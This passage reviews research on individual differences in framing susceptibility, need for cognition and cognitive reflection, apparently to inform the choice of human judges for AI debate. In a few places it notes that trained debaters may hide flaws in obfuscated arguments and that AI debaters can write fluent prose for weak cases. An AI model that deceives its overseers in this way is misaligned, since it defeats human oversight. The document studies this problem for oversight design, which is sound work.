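These results do not rule out a trait. The participants were all students and shifted little on most items, and reliability falls when people in a sample resemble one another. The ten-minute gap may also have let them recognize the problems. Adding questions might overcome the noise. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, a reliability of 0.8 would require about 54 pairs on the North American figures and 66 on the Bulgarian ones, assuming the new items were as good as the old ones and measured the same thing.

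Rewriting the questions may be more efficient. Berthet first measured risky-choice framing in 157 French undergraduates with four pairs of problems, and found a reliability of 0.15. He then wrote eight new pairs in which the two versions had the same numbers but different stories. In one pair, the first version described a self-driving vehicle about to kill 120 people in a crowd, and the second described a train about to derail near a village. With these pairs, reliability among 104 adults was 0.74, and the average framing effect was about four times as large.

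Doubling the number of items would by itself have raised reliability only from 0.15 to about 0.26, so something else accounts for most of the increase. The disguise may explain it, although the second group was also older and mostly held degrees. The disguise also has a drawback, since someone may have a good reason to treat a self-driving vehicle differently from a train. Still, this is the best evidence that people differ reliably in their susceptibility to risky-choice framing, at least within a single sitting.

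### Why difference scores are noisy

Any score based on the difference between two answers tends to be less reliable than the answers themselves. Suppose people's answers to each version have a variance of 1, of which 0.8 comes from lasting differences between people and 0.2 from chance. Each answer then has a reliability of 0.8. Suppose also that the two answers correlate at 0.6, because people who like gambles tend to choose them under either wording. The variance of the difference is

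1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Subtracting one answer from the other removes the general liking for gambles, but the chance errors don't cancel. They add up to 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is half of the remaining variance, so the difference has a reliability of only 0.5. In general, when both answers have reliability *r* and correlate at *c*, with equal variances and independent errors, the reliability of the difference is

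(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

Reliability falls to 0.33 if the correlation rises to 0.7, and to 0.2 if it rises to 0.75. The more consistently a group answers, the harder it is to rank its members by consistency, and a pool of good judges would answer very consistently.

Taking absolute differences also makes random variation in answers look like susceptibility. Someone whose opinion is a 3 under both wordings, but who answers 2, 3 or 4 at random each time, would have an average absolute difference of about 0.9 even though the wording has no effect on them. Among the students in the 2022 reassessment, the averages for the risky-choice items ranged from 0.81 to 1.38, so careless or uncertain answers could account for much of the score.

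A signed difference counts a shift as positive only when it goes in the direction that framing predicts, so random wavering averages out to zero. Berthet prefers signed differences on theoretical grounds, but they made his scores less reliable. The four-pair test had a reliability of 0.15 with signed differences and 0.50 with absolute ones. A likely reason is that people differ consistently in how much they waver, and absolute scores count that wavering as susceptibility.

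A debate judge who wavers can still be useful on a panel that votes, but voting won't remove the systematic error of a judge who always leans towards the positively worded side. A screening test based on absolute differences would reject both kinds of judge without telling them apart.

### How noise hides a real relationship

An unreliable test of susceptibility also makes every predictor of susceptibility look weaker than it is. If two characteristics have a true correlation ρ, and the tests of them have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

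ρ × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂).

This reduction is called attenuation. Suppose the true correlation between numeracy and resistance to framing is 0.35, and the tests have reliabilities of 0.8 for numeracy and 0.4 for framing. The expected observed correlation is then 0.35 × √(0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.20. The table shows the same calculation for different framing tests, along with the number of participants needed for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship at the usual 5% significance level.

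| Framing test | Reliability | Expected correlation | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berthet's four pairs | 0.15 | 0.12 | about 530 |
| The example above | 0.40 | 0.20 | about 200 |
| Resistance to Framing scale, Bulgaria | 0.46 | 0.21 | about 170 |
| Berthet's eight disguised pairs | 0.74 | 0.27 | about 110 |

With perfectly reliable tests, about 62 participants would be enough. Many weak or missing correlations between framing and other characteristics may therefore reflect poor measurement. Geiger and colleagues recommend correcting for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, although they would prefer a better scale.

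The correction is more useful to a theorist than to someone choosing judges. It estimates how strongly two characteristics are related in principle, but no test reveals a candidate's true score, so nobody can select judges by it. The correction also magnifies chance errors. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.15, it multiplies the observed correlation by about 2.9, so a correlation that is 0.10 too high by chance becomes 0.29 too high.

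### Whether some people are biased in general

Susceptibility to framing might be one sign of a wider tendency towards biased judgment. If so, researchers could measure it indirectly with tests of other biases, which are often more reliable. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory*, a review of 108 studies, lists 41 biases that researchers can measure in individuals with at least one task. Where researchers have estimated the reliability of these tasks, it is usually above 0.7, but it has repeatedly been low for framing.

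Aczel and colleagues looked for a general tendency toward bias in two large studies. In the first, 1,279 people, mostly Hungarian students, took one of two tests that covered the same 13 biases in different words. The total scores had reliabilities of only 0.37 and 0.23. In the second, 527 English speakers took one of three tests of seven biases, made up of problems that other researchers had used interchangeably. Reliabilities were 0.08, 0.16 and about zero.

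The second study also used factor analysis, which looks for groups of results that rise and fall together. Framing did not group with the other results in any of the three tests. About three quarters of participants avoided the framing effect on two of the tests, but only 53% did on the third, so a person's apparent resistance would have depended partly on which problem their test used.

Each participant in that study answered only one pair of framing problems, so noise could have hidden a common tendency. Berthet's experiments help to show whether it did. In the first, he measured framing and seven other biases, and the correlations between framing and the others ranged from −0.19 to 0.17. Some of the measures were too unreliable for these correlations to be informative. Framing had a reliability of 0.15 and overconfidence 0.36, so even a perfect relationship between them would have produced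 an observed correlation of only about 0.23.

The second experiment is more informative because its measures were much more reliable. Reliability was 0.74 for framing, 0.81 for overconfidence and 0.85 for outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out). Yet framing correlated at 0.06 with overconfidence and −0.10 with outcome bias. Correcting for unreliability changes these only to about 0.08 and −0.13. With 104 participants, a weak positive relationship is still possible, but a strong one is unlikely.

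Research on other biases gives similar results. Berthet describes a study by Teovanović and colleagues that measured seven biases other than framing and found low correlations among them, even though six of the measures had reliabilities above 0.7. People who avoid one reasoning error are apparently not much better at avoiding the rest. A general test of biased thinking is therefore a poor substitute for measuring a judge's susceptibility to framing directly, and neither measure would be enough to show how the judge responds to rhetoric.

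### Persuadability

An older theory by the psychologist William McGuire treats persuasion as two steps, in which a person first takes in a message and then yields to it. The chance of persuasion is roughly the product of the chances of the two steps. The same trait can make one step more likely and the other less likely.

In their meta-analysis, *Self-Esteem and Intelligence Affect Influenceability*, Rhodes and Wood (1992) found that people with medium self-esteem were easier to influence than those with low or high self-esteem. They also found that less intelligent people were easier to influence. The self-esteem pattern could arise if people with higher self-esteem are more likely to take in a message but less likely to yield to it. For example, if people with low, medium and high self-esteem take in a message with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and those who take it in yield with probabilities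 of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their chances of being persuaded are 27%, 36% and 27%.

This is some evidence that persuadability varies with lasting characteristics. But if McGuire was right, whether intelligence makes people more or less persuadable could depend on how difficult the message is. Almost anyone can follow a short advertisement, so intelligence would mainly help people resist it. In a long technical debate, an abler judge might follow a misleading argument and accept it, while a less able judge might miss it. The less able judge might also miss the honest debater's reply, so being hard to influence would not make the verdict right.

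More recent experiments have found small differences between groups. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. The advertisements had small average effects on opinions of the candidates and on voting intentions, and the effects were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Coppock's book *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) draws on a wider range of survey experiments about policy. People who initially disagreed generally moved in the direction of the information they received, and by similar amounts.

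The two lines of research are compatible. The recent experiments mostly compare political and demographic groups and use short messages on public issues, so they do not closely test the effects of intelligence or self-esteem. Their results count against the idea that any large, easily identified part of the public is far more persuadable than the rest, but they do not rule out large differences between individuals. An advertisement that moves everyone by one point has the same average effect as one that moves a tenth of people by ten points and nobody else. If that tenth is spread evenly across the political parties, comparing the parties will not reveal it.

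In most of these experiments, as in the classic framing studies, each person either sees a message or doesn't, so researchers can't observe what that person would have thought otherwise. To find out whether some people are consistently easier to persuade than others, researchers would need to show each participant messages on many unrelated topics and record their opinions before and after each one. They could then check whether the people who changed their opinions most on half of the topics also did so on the other half, and whether this held for weak arguments as well as strong ones.

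## Need for cognition

Susceptibility is hard to measure directly, so researchers have looked for more easily measured traits that might predict it. One of the most studied is need for cognition (NFC), the enjoyment of effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced it in 1982 with a questionnaire of 34 statements. *The efficient assessment of need for cognition* (Cacioppo, Petty and Kao, 1984) described a shorter form with 18 statements, which several of the framing studies below use. People rate how well each statement describes them. Agreeing with "The notion of thinking abstractly is appealing to me" raises the score, and agreeing with "Thinking is not my idea of fun" lowers it.

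The need for cognition scale is fairly reliable. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (Mandel and Kapler, 2018) reports reliabilities of 0.85 among students and 0.95 among online workers, compared with about 0.5 for the Resistance to Framing scale. But a high score shows only that someone wants to think, or claims to, so candidates for a judging job could raise their scores by saying they enjoy hard problems.

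NFC also measures how much people want to think, not how well they do it. In Mandel and Kapler's study, NFC correlated with scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has right and wrong answers, at only 0.26 among the students and 0.19 among the online workers, so it accounted for at most 7% of the variation in scores. The encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition* adds that people low in NFC can think as much and as well as people high in it when a situation clearly demands effort. Judging a debate for pay may be such a situation, in which case NFC would predict less about judges than about students filling in questionnaires.

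Two predictions that psychologists have drawn from the need for cognition (NFC) scale matter for debate. People high in NFC should respond more to argument quality and be less susceptible to framing.

### Responding to argument quality

The first prediction comes from Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, in which good reasons persuade people who think carefully about a message, while cues such as the speaker's credentials persuade people who don't. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion* (Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues, 1986) found that people high in NFC were more likely to think about what a message said. *Individual differences in need for cognition and decision-making competence among leaders* (Carnevale, Inbar and Lerner, 2011) cites a related study of smoking warnings, in which factual messages had more influence on people high in NFC and emotional messages had more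 influence on people low in it.

In the classic experiment, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) had just over 100 people from the top and bottom thirds of NFC scores read either strong or weak arguments for a new comprehensive exam at their university. Readers generally found the strong arguments more convincing, but the difference was larger among those high in NFC. This interaction accounted for 17% of the variation in ratings that the other effects left unexplained, a large figure for a personality measure.

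Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments, tried to reproduce the result with 2,365 students at 20 sites. The students also preferred the strong arguments, but NFC made no detectable difference to the size of that preference. The estimated interaction was practically zero, and its 95% confidence interval had an upper limit of 0.2%.

Petty and Cacioppo responded that the new design had limitations. For example, the project measured NFC with only six statements to save time, and the reliability was 0.67 instead of the 0.87 reported for the full scale. It also included people with middling scores, whereas the original experiment compared the extremes. These two differences would weaken the effect but not eliminate it. If NFC scores are normally distributed, the differences together would reduce the original 17% to about 12%.

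A more serious difference was that the students in Many Labs 3 barely distinguished the strong arguments from the weak ones. Argument strength explained 59% of the remaining variation in the 1983 experiment and only about 3% in the replication, so there was a much smaller preference for strong arguments that NFC could enlarge. But if this explained the failure to replicate, the interaction should have been larger at sites where students distinguished the arguments more sharply, and if anything it was smaller, with a correlation of −0.39 that was not quite significant.

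Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of the criticisms by comparing the Many Labs 3 design with a revised one, and found the original interaction only under the revised design. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then repeated the comparison with 1,219 people at nine sites. They also found the interaction under the revised design, but it explained only about 2.4% of the remaining variation (confidence interval 0.6% to 5.3%). The revised design did not work significantly better than the Many Labs 3 design (p = 0.135).

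NFC therefore probably makes people more responsive to argument quality, but much less than the 1983 experiment suggested. An effect of 2.4% means that someone one standard deviation above the average in NFC rates strong and weak arguments about 0.3 standard deviations further apart than an average person does. That could still be useful in a judge. The dispute did not settle why Many Labs 3 had found no effect, although Ebersole and colleagues recommend the revised design, with large samples, for future research.

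The original study's small sample helps to explain its result. *An open review of Many Labs 3* makes the general point that small published studies are especially likely to report false positives when journals prefer positive results. If the interaction truly explains 2.4% of the variation, an experiment as small as the original would detect it less than half the time. To reach significance in that sample, the interaction had to explain at least 3.4% of the variation, so any significant result would have overstated the true effect.

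These experiments also compare arguments that differ greatly in how convincing most readers find them. A debate judge often has to choose between two arguments that both seem strong, one of which contains a hidden error. Being more responsive to apparent strength would not necessarily help the judge choose correctly.

### Susceptibility to framing

Smith and Levin (1996) provided early support for the second prediction. They divided people into high and low groups at the median NFC score, gave each person one version of one problem, and found a framing effect only in the low group. LeBoeuf and Shafir later pointed out that the high group's choices had also leaned in the usual direction, though not significantly. An effect can easily be significant in one group and nonsignificant in another even when its true size is the same in both.

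LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a larger test with 365 Princeton students and seven problems, again showing each student only one version of each problem. The wording changed answers on all seven. In the disease problem, for instance, 28% chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68% when they read about deaths. NFC did not significantly change the size of the effect on any problem. They also scored each student on how often their answers went in the direction the wording favored. The scores averaged 63%, where 50% would be chance, and their correlation with NFC was 0.02.

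The experiment also tested whether prompting people to think about their choice reduces framing. Half of the students had to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice." This did not reduce framing overall, and in the lung cancer problem the students who gave reasons showed a framing effect while the others did not. However, with 28 interactions tested, one significant result is about what chance would produce. Other researchers have had mixed results with similar instructions. Sieck and Yates (1997) found weaker framing in the disease problem, but only after people had spent 50 minutes on it, and a gap of 18 percentage points remained. Asking judges to write down their reasons may be useful for other purposes, but it does not reliably protect against framing.

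Perhaps wanting to think helps only people who also have the necessary skill. In a study of 206 people, Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004), in *Decision framing*, found no framing effect among those high in both NFC and mathematical skill. In a second study, of 257 people, some participants had to write out the options as they would describe them to a friend. Those high in NFC who did so also showed no framing effect. A plausible explanation is that these people worked out the other version for themselves, for example by converting "200 will be saved" into "400 will die", and so had both descriptions available.

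The subgroups were small, however. If a quarter of the 206 people were high in both characteristics, only about 25 of them read each version, and a comparison that small would miss a real 28-point framing effect about half the time. Simon and colleagues report an interaction, which is better evidence than a missing effect in one subgroup, but it needs replication.

Mandel and Kapler tested NFC alongside several related characteristics in experiments with 190 students and 316 online workers. Participants imagined that a $600 investment had gone wrong, then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same average result. One version described the certain outcome as keeping exactly $200, and the other as losing exactly $400. The word "exactly" ruled out reading "$200" as "at least $200". The researchers also varied which option came first.

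A choice counted as frame-consistent if the person took the sure option in the positive version or the gamble in the negative one. The table shows how the odds of such a choice changed with each extra point on a scale. A figure above 1 means higher scorers were more susceptible, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The scales have different lengths, so the rows are not directly comparable.

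| Characteristic | Students | Online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 1.09 (0.75–1.59) | 1.12 (0.96–1.31) |
| Cognitive reflection | 1.30 (0.90–1.85) | 0.98 (0.79–1.22) |
| Subjective numeracy (self-rated) | 0.73 (0.50–1.06) | 0.81 (0.61–1.08) |
| Actively open-minded thinking (willingness to consider evidence against one's beliefs) | 1.35 (0.89–2.05) | 1.21 (0.92–1.61) |
| Preference for "right-brain" over "left-brain" thinking | not included | 1.14 (0.97–1.35) |

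Every interval includes 1, so none of the characteristics significantly predicted susceptibility. Neither did sex or age. If anything, the estimates for NFC suggest that people with higher NFC were more susceptible to framing. Among the students, cognitive reflection had a simple correlation of 0.16 with frame-consistent choices. By Mandel and Kapler's coding, this means that more reflective students were more susceptible, although they describe it as the predicted direction. Students who read the positive version happened to have higher reflection scores, and after adjusting for this, the correlation fell to 0.11 and was no longer significant.

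A single choice is a very noisy measure of susceptibility, since people who ignore the wording will still make the frame-consistent choice half the time. The expected share of frame-consistent choices is 50% plus half the framing effect. The effect among the online workers was about 17 percentage points, and 58% of their choices were frame-consistent. If the whole effect had come from people with NFC scores in the lower half, the correlation between NFC and frame-consistent choice would have been about −0.14. The actual correlation was 0.10, with a confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.21. The experiment was therefore large enough to provide evidence against the idea that NFC strongly protects people from framing, although it did not test NFC in combination with mathematical skill.

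The results change when each person sees both versions. LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 other students both wordings of two problems, with 50 minutes between wordings for the disease problem and 25 minutes for one about an election. In the disease problem, 79% of students high in NFC chose the same program both times, compared with 65% of those low in NFC. In the election problem, the figures were 68% and 56%.

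Carnevale and colleagues found a weaker relationship among 161 leaders, mostly from American government and the military, who were attending courses at Harvard. The leaders took the Resistance to Framing test, which also presents both versions, and their scores had a correlation of 0.16 with NFC (confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.31). Correcting for unreliable measurement would raise the estimate to roughly 0.24. Based on the uncorrected correlation, choosing only candidates in the top third of NFC scores would make the average judge about 0.17 standard deviations more resistant on this test.

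Many of the leaders reported calculating expected values, which don't depend on how a problem describes the options. This may partly explain why NFC helped, since people who enjoy thinking are presumably more willing to do the arithmetic. Most questions in a debate can't be answered with such a calculation.

Need for cognition (NFC) does not always predict susceptibility to framing, even when people see both versions of a problem. Levin and colleagues (2002) found no relationship when they presented the two versions a week apart. Wyszynski and Diederich (2023), in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, also found none when people made many rapid choices. In their first experiment, 43 students each made 480 choices about diseases, with one or three seconds for each choice. In their second, 262 online participants each made 80 choices, with five seconds for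 each. Every test problem appeared in terms of both survival and death, but participants would have had trouble matching the two versions among so many similar problems in so little time.

Wyszynski and Diederich measured susceptibility to framing in two ways. They counted how often each person's choice differed between the two versions of a problem, and they compared how often people gambled when problems mentioned deaths and when they mentioned survival. NFC did not predict either measure. The other traits they tested, including intuitive thinking, open-minded thinking and attitudes to risk, did not predict the first measure, but some of them predicted the second. For example, online participants who trusted their intuition were less susceptible, and open-minded thinkers were more susceptible, the reverse of what the researchers expected.

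The two methods can disagree because the first, like an absolute difference score, also counts random switching as susceptibility. The second method avoids this problem, but the model used here allowed people to differ in how much they liked gambling and not in how strongly the wording affected them. Such a model can make chance differences between people look like the effect of a characteristic. That may be why both measures of risk attitude were associated with stronger framing effects in the first experiment and weaker ones in the second.

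The table puts the studies side by side.

| Study | What each person saw | Was framing weaker in people high in NFC? |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and Levin | One version | Yes |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, first study | One version | No |
| Simon and colleagues | One version | Only with mathematical skill or after rewriting the options |
| Mandel and Kapler | One version | No |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, second study | Both, 25 to 50 minutes apart | Yes, in consistency between versions |
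| Carnevale and colleagues | Both, in one session | Yes, weakly |
| Levin and colleagues, 2002 | Both, a week apart | No |
| Wyszynski and Diederich | Both, among many rapid choices | No |

Studies tend to find that people high in need for cognition (NFC) are more consistent across framings when they have a reasonable chance of noticing that two problems are the same. Otherwise, they are usually as susceptible to framing as anyone else. The studies by Smith and Levin and by Simon and colleagues are exceptions, but they used small groups, and the larger experiments that showed each participant only one version found no effect of NFC.

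In a debate, high NFC would therefore probably help only judges who hear the evidence described in both ways. Even those judges could favor whichever debater described it first. In LeBoeuf and Shafir's second study, the first wording influenced people high and low in NFC alike, and those high in NFC were then more likely to keep their first answer.

### Thinking hard about a misleading argument

Suppose Bob argues that speed cameras prevent accidents, citing a 30% fall in accidents where a city installed them. He leaves out that the city chose those places after an unusually bad year, so accidents would probably have fallen there anyway. A judge who enjoys thinking might reason that drivers slow down when they see a camera, warn their friends, and stay careful on nearby roads. These ideas are sensible, and they make Bob's conclusion seem better supported than when he stated it.

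Whether extra thinking helps a judge depends on how easy the flaw in an argument is to find. Suppose each thought has a 20% chance of exposing the flaw. A casual judge who has two thoughts will find it 36% of the time, and a thorough judge who has ten will find it 89% of the time. If the debater has hidden the flaw so well that the chance per thought is only 1%, the figures fall to 2% and 10%. The thorough judge still does better, but nine times out of ten none of his ten thoughts counts against the argument, and many of them may support it. Training rewards debaters for making arguments whose flaws are this hard to find.

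Some experiments suggest that this danger is real, because people's attitudes can become more extreme when they simply think about a topic for a while. *Need for cognition and thought-induced attitude polarization* describes conflicting research, in which some studies found that this happens more to people low in NFC and others found that it happens more to people high in it. The paper's own experiment suggests that the first pattern may have appeared because participants guessed what the researchers expected, but it found no such problem with the second.

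Carnevale and colleagues similarly warn that more thinking does not lead to better decisions if the thoughts are biased to begin with. They cite research in which people high in NFC were more affected by explicit priming, where an experimenter openly puts an idea in someone's mind before they make a judgment. LeBoeuf and Shafir mention two effects from persuasion research that appeared only among people high in NFC. Arguments were more persuasive when their wording matched people's moods, and messages encouraging people to get tested for health problems worked better with negative wording than with positive wording.

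In a debate, unlike in these experiments, an opponent can point out the flaw. If Alice tells the judge how the city chose its camera sites, a judge with high NFC is more likely to work out why that matters, and may then discard the ideas that seemed to support Bob. But Alice has to know about the flaw and be able to explain it. In an obfuscated argument she can't locate it, so the judge has only Bob's case to think about, and thinking about it longer may make it more convincing.

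## Cognitive reflection

People who say they enjoy thinking may still accept an easy answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) measures behavior rather than relying on self-report. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced it as a three-question test of the ability or disposition to "resist reporting the first response that comes to mind." In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out how much the ball costs.

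Most people think of 10 cents. The forum post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents is about the right size. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost a dollar more, or $1.10, for a total of $1.20. Let *x* be the price of the ball. Then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. The other two questions also have tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and people have to say when it covered half the lake. Many answer 24 days, but the correct answer is 47.

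A misleading argument can work the same way, by leading the judge to a conclusion that seems too obvious to check. People who question "10 cents" might also question a conclusion that is appealing because of its wording.

### Reflection and errors of reasoning

Much of the case for the test rests on an experiment by Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) with 346 university students, mostly in their first year. The students took the CRT along with 15 problems from research on biased judgment, such as whether a coin that has landed heads five times is now more likely to land tails. On average, they got 0.7 out of three CRT questions right, and 56% got none right.

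The students also evaluated five logical arguments. One was "All living things need water. Roses need water. Therefore, roses are living things." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because things that aren't alive might need water too. People who accept the argument show belief bias, which Irving and colleagues worry about in debate judges.

CRT scores correlated 0.42 with scores on the 15 problems and 0.36 with scores on the logical arguments. Toplak and colleagues then added the two sets of scores together. Intelligence tests explained 17.3% of the variation in the total. Tests of mental control, such as switching between tasks, explained another 5.6%, and questionnaires about thinking habits another 2.1%. The CRT explained a further 11.2%. The researchers concluded that intelligence tests measure people's ability to think, whereas the CRT also measures whether they use it.

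### Framing on its own

The disease problem was one of the 15 problems. Each student answered both versions, and those who chose the same program both times got a point. *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* (Sinayev and Peters, 2015) and *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* both cite this experiment as evidence of a link between the CRT and framing. However, the experiment's main analyses used total scores, and framing contributed only one point in 15. The total could have the same correlation with the CRT even if the framing problem were uncorrelated with it.

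Later results suggest that the framing problem has little in common with the others. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, gave most of the same problems to 252 online workers and 567 people preparing for a graduate admissions test. The framing problem's correlations with the rest of the set were 0.11 and 0.06, neither clearly different from zero, compared with 0.40 and 0.32 for one of the problems about the gambler's fallacy.

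These figures roughly indicate how well reflection could predict framing. Attali and Bar-Hillel's participants also took a long test of CRT and mathematics questions. That test had correlations of 0.57 and 0.59 with the full set of reasoning problems. If framing is related to the test only through what the test shares with the other problems, the correlation between framing and the test would be about 0.10 in the first group and 0.06 in the second.

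*A neuroimaging investigation of attribute framing and individual differences* (Murch and Krawczyk, 2014) found a much stronger relationship between cognitive reflection and susceptibility to attribute framing, though in a small sample. The study asked 19 people whether statements about their character were accurate. The statements put the same claims in positive form, such as "I am loyal at least 75% of the time," or negative form, such as "I am not loyal at most 25% of the time." People accepted 93% of the positive statements but only 47% of the negative ones. The ten least susceptible people averaged 1.44 on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), while the nine most susceptible all scored zero.

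This striking difference comes from a tiny sample, and the researchers chose the dividing line after seeing the scores. The less susceptible group also did better on a reading test used to estimate intelligence. That matters because the negative statements are hard to understand, and some people may have misread and rejected them. In Mandel and Kapler's much larger experiments, CRT scores did not significantly predict susceptibility.

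Direct tests have so far provided little support for the prediction that reflective people are less susceptible to risky-choice framing, but the prediction has a theoretical basis. Frederick's original research found that people with high CRT scores were more willing than others to gamble for gains and to accept sure losses, which runs against the usual pattern in the disease problem. If their attitude to risk depends less on whether they are facing gains or losses, describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains should affect their choices less.

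### Whether the CRT is only a mathematics test

All three CRT questions require arithmetic. The intelligence tests that Toplak and colleagues used covered vocabulary and visual patterns, so the CRT might have added so much simply because it was the only test of mathematical problem-solving. Sinayev and Peters examined this possibility by dividing CRT performance into two steps.

Their method depends on the kind of mistake a person makes. Someone who says the ball costs 10 cents has failed to reject the tempting answer. Someone who says 15 cents has rejected it but then miscalculated. Sinayev and Peters therefore gave each person two scores:

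- The reflection score is the share of answers that are not the tempting one, whether right or wrong.
- The calculation score is the share of those remaining answers that are correct.

Suppose a person answers five questions, giving the tempting answer to two, the correct answer to two and some other wrong answer to one. Her reflection score is 3/5 and her calculation score is 2/3. For their first study, the researchers estimated the same two abilities with a statistical model that also accounted for some questions being harder than others.

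The second step was harder than many psychologists had assumed. In a survey of American adults, 78% said the ball cost 10 cents, 14% gave the correct answer and 8% gave another wrong answer. More than a third of the people who did not answer 10 cents still got the question wrong.

Sinayev and Peters then tested which score predicted good judgment among 1,225 of these adults. One measure was whether people gave consistent estimates of complementary risks. Someone who sees an 80% chance of driving without an accident over the next five years, and a 40% chance of having one, has given estimates totaling 120%. The researchers call this framing inconsistency, although it tests whether people's probabilities add up to 100%, not whether wording changes their choices. More reflective people made fewer of these errors (r = −0.20). But when the analysis included calculation, reflection did not significantly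 predict the errors, while calculation and a separate test of numeracy did.

In a second study, of 939 people, Sinayev and Peters combined seven measures of poor decision-making, including overconfidence, impatience and inconsistent choices between gambles. After they accounted for intelligence, age, gender, education and income, reflection explained another 0.4% of the variation, just short of statistical significance. Calculation then explained a further 1% and numeracy a further 2%. Numeracy also predicted good financial outcomes, such as saving for retirement and avoiding payday loans, but reflection did not. They concluded that the CRT predicts good decisions because it measures numerical ability.

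The two steps are difficult to separate completely. People need arithmetic both to discover that 10 cents is wrong and to find the right answer, so a reflection score will always include some numerical ability. Carelessness can also raise the score. Someone who types 7 for every question avoids all the tempting answers and gets a perfect reflection score. Sinayev and Peters removed the few people who were obviously doing this, and found similar results with a method that gives unusual respondents less weight.

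Pennycook and Ross (2016), in a commentary also called *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, objected to Sinayev and Peters's choice of outcomes. They argued that reflection is partly a willingness to think, which matters most when nothing prompts people to think carefully. Several of the measures offered money for good choices, which may have made everyone willing to think. Pennycook and Ross applied the same two scores to earlier data on religious belief, traditional moral values and moral judgments about disgusting acts, and found the reverse pattern. Reflection predicted all three outcomes, while calculation and numeracy predicted none.

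If Pennycook and Ross are right about incentives, reflection may predict less about a judge who is paid a bonus for correct verdicts than about someone filling in a questionnaire. Sinayev and Peters similarly suggest that some of their results may be explained by everyone reflecting enough when money is at stake. Numerical ability would still matter, because a bonus can't give judges a skill they lack.

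Attali and Bar-Hillel took the objection further by comparing CRT questions with ordinary mathematics questions from a graduate admissions test. Five mathematics questions without tempting wrong answers predicted performance on the reasoning problems as well as five CRT questions did, with a correlation of 0.52 for each set. Statistically, the two kinds of question seemed to measure almost the same ability. Attali and Bar-Hillel concluded that CRT questions are excellent mathematics questions but not a special kind of problem.

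They then worked with Frederick, Kahneman and Andrew Meyer on a study to settle the disagreement. In *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024) gave 4,407 people eight CRT questions and eight mathematics questions of similar difficulty. They used both tests together to predict four outcomes. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome rises when one test score rises by one standard deviation and the other score stays the same.

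| Outcome | Mathematics test | CRT |
|---|---|---|
| Basic numeracy | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Beliefs, such as rejecting the paranormal | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Choices about delay and risk | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Trick questions without mathematics | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The CRT predicted every outcome better than the mathematics test did, except numeracy, which the mathematics test predicted better. Attali and Bar-Hillel therefore co-authored a paper rejecting their earlier conclusion. The two tests still correlate strongly (0.75), so a high CRT score usually indicates mathematical ability as well.

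Researchers can use trick questions to test reflection without arithmetic. *Tell Us What You Really Think*, a study of a verbal version of the CRT, gives this example: if you are running a race and pass the person in second place, what place are you in? The tempting answer is first, but the correct one is second. After correcting for measurement error, Meyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between their own non-mathematical questions and the CRT. They acknowledge that their strongest claims depend on such corrections, which estimate what a much longer test would show.

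### What happens when someone points out the mistake

Meyer and colleagues also told people which questions they had got wrong and let them try again. The average CRT score rose from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight, so people corrected fewer than a quarter of their mistakes. The second-chance scores were more like scores on a mathematics test. They predicted numeracy better than the original scores did, but predicted performance on the non-mathematical trick questions much less well.

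An opponent in a debate gives the judge a similar second chance. Suppose Bob argues that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents, and Alice replies that he is wrong. The judge no longer has to suspect an error unprompted, but still needs enough mathematics to tell who is right. Reflection should therefore matter less, and knowledge of the subject more, when the honest debater can identify the error. A good reply would also explain the mistake, which the experiment did not do, so debate judges might correct more of their errors than these participants did.

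Reflection would help more when nobody can point to the error, as in an obfuscated argument. But as with need for cognition, it would help little if the flaw is very hard to find.

### Judging whether claims are true

On Meyer and colleagues' belief scale, people decided which claims to accept, which is closer to a judge's work than making choices about money. The 17 items covered evolution, religion, the paranormal, and sentences that sound profound but mean nothing. People with higher CRT scores were more likely to accept evolution and reject the rest. Their tendency to reject the meaningless sentences is especially relevant because AI debaters can produce fluent prose whether or not they have a good argument.

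But a judge can reject more false claims without being better at telling true claims from false ones. Suppose one judge accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, and a second accepts 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The second judge accepts fewer false claims only because he accepts fewer claims of both kinds. The gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims is 40 points for both judges. A third judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a gap of 60 points and is better at telling them apart.

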